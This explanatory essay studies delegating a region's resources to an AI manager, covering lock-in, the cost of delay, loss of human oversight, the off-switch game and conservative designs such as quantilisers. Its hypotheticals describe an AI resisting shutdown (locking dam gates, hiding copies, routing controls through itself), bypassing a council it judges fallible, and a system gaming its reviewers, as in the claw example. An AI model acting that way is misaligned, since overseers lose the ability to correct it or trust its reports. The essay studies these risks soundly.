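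Suppose the council thinks an objective for the region's manager is equally likely to be right or wrong. Adopting a right objective is worth 100 to the residents, and adopting a wrong one permanently leaves them 100 worse off, so committing now is worth 0 on average. If the council can instead wait to find out which it is, and waiting reduces the benefit by 5 per cent, it will adopt a right objective and gain 95 or reject a wrong one and lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 47.5 on average.

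| Confidence that the objective is right | Commit now | Wait and find out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 47.5 |
| 90% | 80 | 85.5 |
| 95% | 90 | 90.3 |
| 99% | 98 | 94.1 |

The council should commit at once only if it is more than about 95 per cent sure of its objective. This threshold assumes that a mistake is permanent. If the council could instead discover a wrong objective after adopting it and return to its starting point, then with even odds, committing first would be at least as good as waiting only if the total loss from a mistake were at most 5. That total includes the damage done before anyone noticed and any loss from changing back. The loss from a badly drafted tariff might be that small, but the loss from a collapsed aquifer would not.

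Waiting also has risks. At 90 per cent confidence, it is better than committing now by only 5.5 points. Suppose an outside catastrophe could destroy the whole benefit during the wait, and committing now would avert it. Committing would then be better if the risk of catastrophe were above about 6.4 per cent. A region facing a severe drought that only the AI system could manage might be in this position. At even odds, committing is worth nothing, so no such risk short of certainty would justify it.

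The table assumes that waiting reveals whether the objective is right. If waiting reveals nothing, a council that is 90 per cent confident will commit anyway, and will average 75.5 instead of the 80 it would have had by committing at once. Waiting for partial knowledge can be just as useless. For example, a test might give the correct verdict 80 per cent of the time, whether the objective is right or wrong. For a council that thinks the odds are even, waiting for this test is worth 28, much better than committing blindly. But a council that starts at 90 per cent confidence would still be 69 per cent confident after a bad result and would go ahead, so waiting gains it nothing. For that council, the test would need to be right about 94 per cent of the time to be worth the delay. Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests can expose the most capable planning agents, which gives the council a reason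 for caution but also a reason to doubt the value of a few more years of testing.

### How AI could make institutions last

Rulers have often tried to make their institutions permanent, and have nearly always failed. MacAskill lists the reasons in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Rulers die, they cannot choose the next generation's values, and they cannot set up institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. Inventions, natural disasters, rebellions and rival states also upset their plans. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, may weaken all these causes of change within a few decades of its arrival.

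The argument about institutions comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In Forethought's account of it, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand the text and aim to enforce it. The power puts the AGI in charge of the country, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever a court has to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could make a binding treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's military systems would obey.

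The check against the original is the most worrying step for delegation, because it preserves whatever the first AGI took its instructions to mean, including any value specification error. Suppose that by the charter's sixtieth year, the region's manager had learned how much residents cared about the wetland and had started to protect it. A copy from the first year, which knew only about income and outages, would report this as a fault.

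Values could also last without an enforcer. In MacAskill's examples, people who live indefinitely, as digital minds or through medicine, could hold on to power for just as long. Those who design new minds could give them the prevailing morality, and a dictator could rule without surveillance if every subject's design guaranteed loyalty. People able to edit their own beliefs might make themselves so certain of a religion or a party line that no evidence could change their minds. There would also be fewer shocks. Once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything it could, no invention would upset the existing order, and a single world power would have no rivals. If star systems were easy to defend, the first groups to settle them could keep them for as long as they liked.

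A regime would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders who are secure for ten years use the time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. How well this works depends on whether each period is safer than the one before. If the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first ten years and halves each time the period doubles, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. If the chance stays at 10 per cent, the regime has only about a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty periods, or some ten million years.

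In an interview quoted in *What is lock in*, Finnveden calls a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. His paper with Riedel and Shulman uses a broader definition, in which lock-in happens when there is substantially less uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. This includes a contest between two great powers if the result narrows down the distant future, even if the winner will keep changing its laws. It also includes a ruler who could change course tomorrow but almost certainly never will. The ruler example matters to the council because a manager's successors might be free in theory to abandon its plans but have no wish to.

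Sceptics reply that the effects of present actions fade over time, as the effects of most past decisions have. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that constant change in the past does not guarantee constant change in the future, but it is not evidence that history will settle into a lasting state. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could produce societies that are stable for billions of years, but he lists the idea among the weakest parts of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

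The AGI constitution also has two demanding technical requirements. First, its founders must be able to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend, which means solving the problem that makes delegation dangerous in the first place. If they fail, they could still create a lasting system, but it would pursue whatever goal it had actually learned. Second, the arrangement must almost never break down. For an even chance of surviving a million years, the risk of breakdown would have to average less than about one in 1.4 million a year. Backups and self-checking could make such reliability possible, but nobody has yet built an institution that comes near it.

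MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and readers who think values will keep drifting can reasonably choose a much lower figure. But under a hundred-year charter, lock-in could do harm without lasting a million years, because a regime that residents could not change for three generations would last for the rest of the voters' lives.

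### What waiting costs

A council that keeps its options open also gives up whatever the system could have provided. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) gives the largest estimate of this loss, based on a delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumes that the supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, that each can power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that a human mind needs at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Each century of delay then means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. If each star supports only ten billion biological humans, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

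Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades would lose only a tiny share of what is possible, while an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a ten-year wait is justified if it reduces the risk by one part in a hundred million. He defines existential risk to include anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of Earth-originating life, so an irrevocable handover to an AI with a badly wrong objective could count.

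Forethought's essay gives a reason to reduce the figure. After human extinction, another species might rebuild civilisation, or aliens might eventually settle this part of space, and MacAskill gives each of these roughly even odds. If such replacements would be as good as humanity's descendants, preventing extinction is worth about 75 per cent less than it seems. One percentage point would then justify a delay of 2.5 million years, still far longer than anyone would consider waiting. An AI takeover is different because the AI would probably build its own civilisation. Whether that would be a disaster in the long run depends on how the AI's values compare with those of the people it displaced.

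The conclusion changes for people who care mainly about those already alive. On this "person-affecting" view, nobody is harmed by never existing, but a long delay means everyone now alive dies before the benefits arrive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this view to launching AI far more capable than people, a step that may be as hard to undo as any delegation. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million for each year of delay. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if they survive its launch, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

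That model offers only a choice between now and never. In a second one, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, and the best time to launch is when another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than another year of ordinary deaths would cost. The waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends an immediate launch. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50 per cent.

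| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

A long wait isn't worthwhile if research is slow, because waiting achieves too little, or if it is fast, because the work is done sooner. Giving less weight to the distant future generally lengthens the delay in this model, but can shorten it if life after the launch would be much better than life now. The risks in the last column are high because the potential gain is large and the model excludes future generations, whose loss dominates the calculation in *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom acknowledges that he has left the impersonal view for later work, so the two papers address different questions.

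The person-affecting result is also less appealing than the surgery analogy suggests. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. By the same arithmetic, killing 97 per cent of the population to give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each would be an improvement, because it raises the average from 40 years to 42, but few people would accept that trade. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader objected that a count of life-years leaves out people's wishes that the world not end and that they live in a world they understand. The reply was that the model is meant as one component of a more complete ethical view.

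Bostrom comes closest to the economists' idea of option value when he adds safety tests. A planner starts without knowing how dangerous the system is, and each test fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. The best policy is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures. These tests are good at catching very dangerous systems but poor at separating similar levels of risk. A system with a constant risk of 10 per cent would pass five tests in a row 59 per cent of the time, and one with a constant risk of 20 per cent would do so 33 per cent of the time. Bostrom also says that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

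Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a dangerous system has been built, when researchers can study the system itself and use its help. In his models, the best choice is therefore often to pause for months or a few years between building the system and deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For the region, this would mean building the manager and studying it at length before giving it control of the dam gates. The advice is risky if a finished system can escape or its owners cannot resist using it, because the pause would then begin too late.

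A pause can also do harm beyond the delay itself. Developers may move to countries with fewer scruples, or governments may exempt military projects. Faster chips and better algorithms may accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. A temporary moratorium may even become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because people can find a reason to wait a little longer at each new launch date. Proposals to postpone decisions about the far future face the same problem. In the earlier example, a council that is 90 per cent confident should commit at once if the chance that its wait never ends is above about 6.4 per cent, while a council with even odds should still wait.

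## How people lose the ability to correct the system

A pause helps only if the council can still change course afterwards. To correct the AI system, the council has to see a mistake in time, recognise it as a mistake, have people who can do the work differently, be able to afford the change, and meet no resistance from the system. It can lose any of these abilities without voting to give them up.

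### Decisions that come too fast to review

A manager that trades electricity and adjusts pumps might make 10,000 decisions a day. If each takes ten minutes to review, one person can check 48 in an eight-hour day, so the council would need more than 200 reviewers to check everything. Ten reviewers could check about 5 per cent. If they pick decisions at random and the manager repeats the same mistake in one decision out of every thousand, they have about a 97 per cent chance of finding it within a week. But they would have a 95 per cent chance of missing a single disastrous contract.

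Fast automated systems can also trigger harmful reactions in each other. In the Flash Crash of 2010, high-frequency trading programs reacted to one another and drove share prices down sharply within minutes. The programs were simple by today's standards, and the crash was an accident. Two regional AI managers that bought power from each other could disrupt energy prices in a similar way before either region's council had time to meet.

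The council would notice unread decisions piling up, and it would learn of more and more of them from the people affected. This is tolerable as long as the council can reverse bad decisions afterwards. It is too late to correct the system once the manager can make an irreversible commitment, such as a forty-year sale of water rights, faster than anyone can stop it.

### Approval by habit

Hiring more reviewers doesn't help if they can't tell good plans from bad ones. Experts in chess and Go already struggle to say whether a program's surprising move is a blunder or brilliant, and a plan for an aquifer is harder to judge because it lacks those games' fixed rules and clear winner.

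Reviewers who judge the system by how its work looks may also train it to look good. In one experiment, a person rewarded an AI system for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and was easier. An AI manager that learned from councillors' approval could similarly become better at writing reassuring reports than at running reservoirs.

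*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might look in a national government. Politicians still make the decisions in name, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Oversight boards still meet, but the decisions are too complex for them to review without more AI.

In the region, the visible signs of this loss would be shorter meetings and an approval rate close to 100 per cent. An excellent manager would produce the same record, so the council needs another test. It could ask outside engineers to hide a few deliberately bad plans among the manager's proposals. If councillors reject most of these, their vote still provides some protection. If they approve bad plans as readily as good ones, they can no longer correct the manager by voting, though a council with better advisers might still be able to.

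### Letting other AI systems supervise

The council could use AI to handle the volume and difficulty of the decisions. One tool is a reward model, which learns to predict how people would rate a system's behaviour and can then rate far more of it than people could read. Early experiments found that a reward model let systems learn from a small amount of human feedback. But when people stopped supplying new ratings, the systems in training eventually found undesirable behaviour that the model still scored highly. The council would therefore still need its human evaluators after the first few years.

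The council could also delegate supervision to a second AI system, which might have an overseer of its own. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing conclusions and a human judge rewards the more persuasive one. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. An engineer who couldn't plan a dam might still follow an argument about whether a particular slope will hold. The method fails if the flaws in a deceptive argument are too hard for the opponent to find, or if the judge can't tell a true accusation from a false one.

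Adding AI checkers helps less if they make the same mistakes. If each checker misses 10 per cent of bad plans and their errors are independent, only one bad plan in a thousand gets past three checkers. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, about one in twenty gets through. Checkers built from the same model, or trained on similar data, could easily share one. The council could detect a shared blind spot by having people examine a random sample of the plans that every checker had passed, but only while it still employed people who could judge them.

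It is easier to check whether a manager has stayed within its task than to predict the long-term effects of its decisions. For example, a reviewer can tell whether it had permission to buy farmland without predicting what the purchase will do in fifty years. Developers can penalise a system for going beyond its instructions even when the result is good, so that it learns to do only what people have asked. This works well for narrow jobs, but the region's charter is so broad that almost any purchase could count as part of the task.

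### Skills and institutions that disappear

If nobody can take over from the manager, the council may recognise a mistake but be unable to correct it. Skills may start to disappear before the manager has replaced anyone. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and firms stop investing in abilities they expect AI to make worthless, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. In the region, students might stop choosing hydraulic engineering in the charter's first year because they doubt it will lead to a career.

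Suppose the region starts with 200 engineers, needs 60 to run the water and power by hand, and recruits nobody. If 5 per cent of those remaining leave each year, the number falls below 60 after about 23 years. But if a new engineer needs ten years of training, the council has to start recruiting again by about year 13, when about 100 engineers remain and there appears to be no shortage. If the council waited until it was short of engineers, it couldn't safely dismiss the manager for ten years.

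The real deadline could be earlier, because engineers who only watch screens get out of practice. The council could check by running the grid by hand for a day each year and recording how long the work takes and how often the staff have to ask the manager for help. It would also need to keep paper maps, spare parts, suppliers who will deal with a person, and a court that can hear a dispute without the manager's records.

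### Rivals that supervise less

All these precautions cost money. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage to firms that give AI systems more control, and perhaps to go out of business. They expect similar pressure on states, which compete in military strength as well as wealth.

If the neighbouring region stops reviewing its manager's decisions and its economy grows by 4 per cent a year instead of 2, it will be twice as rich as this one after 36 years. Businesses will have moved there long before that. The council would receive a series of requests to shorten one review or drop one drill, each with a figure for what the neighbours save. Every request might be reasonable by itself. It becomes too late to restore the checks when the region can no longer afford them, or when the businesses that depend on fast decisions have enough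 influence to keep them from returning.

Competitive pressure varies widely between the manager's tasks. Residents can't easily buy tap water from another region, so the council can supervise the waterworks slowly and lose little, but the investment fund competes with funds around the world. Large companies can often resist the pressure because they have enough spare cash to absorb some inefficiency, and governments can punish firms that cause serious harm. Competition is therefore most dangerous where oversight is expensive, there are many rivals, and no authority can set a minimum standard for all of them.

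### A system that resists correction

An AI manager with a long planning horizon may also have its own reasons to avoid being shut down, since it would lose many years of results. It could resist openly by locking the dam gates, or less visibly by keeping copies of itself outside the region, routing the manual controls through its own software, or advising against every proposal that would make it easier to replace.

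The council might notice that shutdown drills kept failing for plausible reasons, or that the AI manager always advised expanding its own role. But it might notice nothing if the manager waited to resist until it was likely to succeed. By then, every physical control might depend on the manager's cooperation, and it would be too late for the council to object.

Whether a system has a reason to resist correction depends partly on how it regards its own objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a simple case with one robot and one human. The robot has a plan worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. If the robot is off, the outcome is worth 0. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what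 U is. She can't write her values down, but she can judge a plan when she sees it.

If the human judges correctly, she allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. By waiting, the robot gets the benefit of good plans and avoids the damage from bad ones. Its incentive to wait is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the robot's expectation. Theorem 1 states that Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot useful information, much as a free test would. By contrast, a robot gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning, because lightning strikes good and bad plans alike.

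The region's manager might plan to flood a valley for a reservoir. The reservoir is worth 10 to the residents if they don't much mind losing the valley, and −20 if they do. The last column of the table shows how often the council can be wrong before the manager does better by going ahead without asking, assuming the council is as likely to misjudge a good plan as a bad one.

| Manager's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a council that never errs | Highest error rate at which asking is worthwhile |
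|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A manager that is 80 per cent confident has good reason to consult even a rather poor council. At 99 per cent, it has reason to bypass any council that is wrong more than about one time in fifty. A completely certain manager gains nothing from asking, and expects a worse result if the council might answer wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off-switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

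They also derive a formula for a human who makes mistakes, on the assumption that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan of value U, and π′ is the rate at which this probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decisions depend on the plan's value. The second term is the loss from letting her interrupt. If councillors approve everything by habit, both terms are zero for any plan that the manager expects to be good. The manager then has no reason either to bypass the council or to keep it informed.

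A manager would probably become more confident as it watched the council make thousands of decisions over a century. If that confidence were justified, the residents would lose little when it stopped asking. But a manager that treats its charter as a complete statement of what the residents want is wrongly certain. When the council tries to save the wetland, the charter gives the manager no reason to think the councillors might be right, so it treats their objection as an error. The game's reassuring result therefore doesn't apply to systems with a fixed proxy objective, which most need correcting.

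Designers can't solve this problem by making a system as uncertain as possible about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait for a human decision but less useful. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from, and an AI managing a region's resources has a very large number.

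The game covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about her values. If the robot could learn about them another way, it might do better to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself whether to continue. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) objects that the original analysis treats the human as an irrational player instead of a strategic one, and calculates the robot's best action only under unrealistic assumptions. This is a fair criticism of the formula for human error, which relies on the normal distribution. Theorem 1 doesn't need that distribution, but it does assume that the human always judges correctly, which isn't true of any real council.

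### Losing control when every system obeys

People could lose influence even if AI systems never resisted an order. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment and argue that it could become permanent without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, the people in charge have less need to keep everyone else healthy,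 educated and reasonably content.

Countries that live mainly on income such as oil revenue, which political scientists call "rentier states", already depend less on their citizens and tend to answer less to them. The region could become one by the charter's fortieth year, with the fund's profits paying for public services and machines repairing the pipes. By then there might be no water workers left to strike, whereas a strike in the fifth year would have forced the council to listen.

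Trouble in one part of society can also spread to the others. If residents lose their wages, supporting them from the region's fund solves an economic problem but makes them dependent on whoever controls the fund. Companies that profit from automation can pay for political campaigns and advertising that favour more of it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from one in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy or food until they can no longer afford it. The milder outcome would be hard to recognise as a problem because incomes would be rising.

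To detect the process early, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. The council could also track how much of its budget comes from residents' taxes. Nobody knows what level of any of these measures would mean it was too late, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding such thresholds as an open research question.

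*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. Truthful AI advisers would warn leaders who were about to lose control, and only a few governments and companies would need to agree on a remedy. The author guesses that universal disempowerment with technical alignment solved is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

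The same notes argue that handing decisions to aligned AI could strengthen human control. This seems plausible for the region, where amateur councillors already sign much of what their engineers give them because they can't follow the details. An honest AI adviser that explained each option in plain language, including which residents would lose by it, would let councillors settle questions they now leave to specialists. The benefit depends on the adviser being honest and the councillors continuing to make the decisions.

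People's ability to correct the system also depends on whose interests the adviser serves. *Also very rough response*, by someone who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that a government's AI systems would serve the government as an institution, and that the people nominally in charge would rubber-stamp its decisions. He compares this to Britain's tax authority, which collects revenue in the King's name although the King has almost no say in how it is spent. Another participant in the discussion answers that kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, which is closer to a violent AI takeover than to a gradual loss of power. That is a good objection to the historical parallel, but the British case still shows that an office can keep its title after losing its power.

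Property may also protect people less well than wages do. According to another reply in the same discussion, someone who loses their savings won't starve if they can still work, but a pensioner who loses a pension might. If all income came from capital, residents would rely entirely on the state to enforce their claims to it.

Giving every resident a loyal AI representative would help somewhat. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, also by a co-author of the paper, predicts that companies and governments will have representatives too, with more computing power and better coordination. A resident who used a cheap assistant to dispute a water bill would face a manager that could spend a thousand times as much on the argument. The essay concludes that people would also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. One commenter proposes that the government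 give every citizen an equally powerful AI system and let these systems debate in a giant parliament. That would remove the inequality, but citizens would first have to control the government that enforced the rules.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how those technologies developed. People also act on what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing control to AI could similarly provoke serious conflict before the systems can take over much. It is hard to predict which side the public would take, because even prominent AI researchers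 such as Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic.

Opposition could restore oversight if it came early enough. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI surveillance and policing might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. In the charter's fifth year, residents who objected could refuse to work, refuse to pay or vote the council out. By the fortieth year, they might have only the vote, and the council might have forgotten how to run the region without its AI manager.

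## Designs that delegate less

The council could keep more of its power to correct the manager by handing over less. Some designs limit the manager's objective or how hard it searches for the best plan. Others change how it learns, or separate making plans from carrying them out. Each gives up something an unrestricted manager might deliver, and several come with a proof of what the council gets in return.

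### Changing the objective and leaving the rest alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove theorems about how much damage a fixed, incomplete objective can do, and they also study two changes to their model that prevent that damage.

One such design is impact avoidance, in which the system maximises the attributes in its objective but must hold every omitted attribute at its starting level. A gain in the proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. In the four-attribute example, income and supply start at 3 units each, and wetland and residents' say in decisions start at 6 each. The manager can use the spare resources to raise true value to 19.5 out of a possible 20, and then it has to stop. The result is worse if the region starts in a bad state. If the wetland and the residents' say start at 1, they stay at 1, and true value cannot rise above 16.

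This restriction is hard to write down. If the council left the wetland out of the charter because nobody thought of it, nobody will put it on a list of things to protect either. Some researchers therefore try to limit the system's effect on the world as a whole, for example by penalizing differences from how the world would have been without the system. That comparison is fairly clear over a day, but by the charter's sixtieth year nobody could say what the region would have looked like without its manager.

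The other change is to revise the objective at regular intervals. At each review, the council looks at what has happened and gives the manager a new objective, keeps the old one or switches the manager off. Revision alone guarantees nothing, because a wasteful manager could ruin the wetland for a tiny gain in income before the first review. In the worst case, the council therefore does best to switch the manager off immediately.

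Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the manager is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to gain something its objective includes. The council also has to base the objective on the attributes where one more unit of resources would add the most true value at that moment. Under these conditions, any rise in the proxy close to the current state also raises true value, so the council has to revise the objective before the manager moves too far from that state.

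The faster the manager makes changes, the more frequent the reviews have to be. If the manager raises income and supply by 0.1 units a year, it reaches the best feasible state, with 5 units of everything, after 20 years. With a council that meets annually, it will overshoot that state by at most 0.1 units, which lowers true value by less than a hundredth of a point. If the manager instead raises income and supply by 0.1 units a day, it passes the best state within three weeks and exhausts the wetland within six, long before the annual meeting.

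Combining the two methods gives the strongest result. In each round, the council picks the attribute where extra resources would add the most value and the one where they would add the least. The manager rebalances those two and holds everything else constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this converges on the best feasible state. In the example, it takes four rounds. Trading wetland for income brings both to 5.2, trading the residents' say for supply brings both to 4.7, and two more rounds bring all four attributes to 5.

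No single objective in that process has to mention all four attributes, so the method can work even when the charter is too short to cover them all. But the council has to know all four and how much the residents care about each, and the manager has to let the council change the objective.

### Choosing at random among the better plans

A quantiliser limits how hard the system optimises. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. The system starts with trusted actions, such as plans that the region's human engineers might propose, each weighted by how likely the engineers are to propose it. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

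Discarding the other plans makes each remaining plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. Expected harm of any kind is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be with the human engineers, provided the measure of harm is never negative. With q at 10 per cent, expected harm can rise at most tenfold, and with q at 1 per cent, at most a hundredfold. The bound applies even to harms nobody has thought of, such as damage to the wetland.

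In the earlier example, a bug in the forecasting program inflates the score of one plan in ten thousand. The table shows what a quantiliser does in this case, assuming the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve. Scores are in standard deviations above the average.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score of the ordinary plans kept | Chance of choosing a faulty plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01% |
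| 10% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 10% |
| 0.01% | none left | 100% |

Each step down the table multiplies the risk by ten and adds less to the score than the step before. A council that sets q at 10 per cent gets about half the improvement it would get at 0.1 per cent, with a hundredth of the risk.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when a quantiliser is the best choice. He divides performance into a part that the score measures and a hidden part that people show only through their behaviour. For example, engineers may never mention the wetland but still avoid draining it. If the hidden part can do great harm but only limited good, a quantiliser gives the best possible guarantee. If it can do great good but only limited harm, pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better one. If both the harm and the good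 are unlimited, only imitation guarantees anything. The region is probably in the first situation, since a manager is more likely to destroy something valuable by accident than to create it. Adding a bonus for human-like behaviour to the score wouldn't give the same protection, because the system could still settle on one plan that people would almost never choose.

Carey also tested quantilisers in three computer games with misleading scores. One rewarded a car for being far to the right, although its real task was to reach the finish line. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary optimiser learned to make the robot lean until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the optimiser could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey trained the quantilisers to copy only the highest-scoring human attempts.

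The quantilisers beat the optimiser at all three games, but they did not consistently beat a system that copied every human attempt. Keeping the top 1 per cent of attempts helped substantially in the hopping game, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain copying in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The experiments suggest that quantilising protects against a bad score more reliably than it improves on human work. Carey's systems were only approximate quantilisers, because they learned from a limited sample of human attempts. A comment on a Forethought newsletter says that how to train a real one is an open problem.

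Repeated decisions weaken the protection. Suppose each of the 36,500 daily decisions in a century carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster when human engineers make it. The risk over the century is then about 3.6 per cent. With q at 1 per cent, the risk per decision could rise to one in ten thousand, and the risk over the century to about 97 per cent.

The quantiliser protects less well against harm that takes several steps. If human engineers take a certain kind of questionable step once in a hundred opportunities, they take five in a row only once in ten billion. But each step could rank in the top 1 per cent of options when it comes up, so the quantiliser might take all five. It can make each step up to a hundred times as likely, and therefore the whole sequence up to ten billion times as likely.

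The council could avoid this by choosing one century-long strategy at random, so that the hundredfold limit covers the whole period. It would need a trusted range of such strategies to choose from, which nobody has. The limit would also be useless if the trusted engineers had a 1 per cent chance of ruining the aquifer over the century, because a hundredfold increase would permit certain ruin.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) examines multi-step tasks where the reward signal is wrong in some situations. Its guarantee for quantilising agents becomes weak when an agent must spend much of its time travelling between rewarding situations. The guarantee still rules out a complete loss, an improvement on ordinary reward maximisers.

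### Assuming the worst about unfamiliar situations

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that avoids causing harmful events that have never happened before, even if its designers can't say what those events are. The agent assigns a probability to each of many hypotheses about how the world works. It keeps the most probable ones, adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the plan with the highest expected reward under the least favourable of these hypotheses. If the agent estimates that a human mentor might do much better, or if every plan could turn out worthless, it lets the mentor choose the next action.

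Suppose the region's aquifer has never fallen below a depth of 40 metres. One hypothesis fits everything the agent has observed, but predicts that all rewards will stop forever once the water falls below that level. No observation can rule this hypothesis out while the water stays above 40 metres. If β is large enough to include it, the worst-case value of any plan that lowers the water past 40 metres is zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. Nobody has to tell the agent that aquifers can collapse, because a similar hypothesis exists for every event that is simple enough for its hypotheses to describe.

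Theorem 11 gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent never causes a particular unprecedented event on its own initiative:

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the initial probability of the hypothesis that the event ends all rewards. If w is one in a million, 99 per cent assurance requires a β of 99.999999 per cent. At 95 per cent, the theorem gives no assurance about that event at all. Cohen and Hutter suggest that letting the mentor make the decisions for a long initial period could in effect make w much larger.

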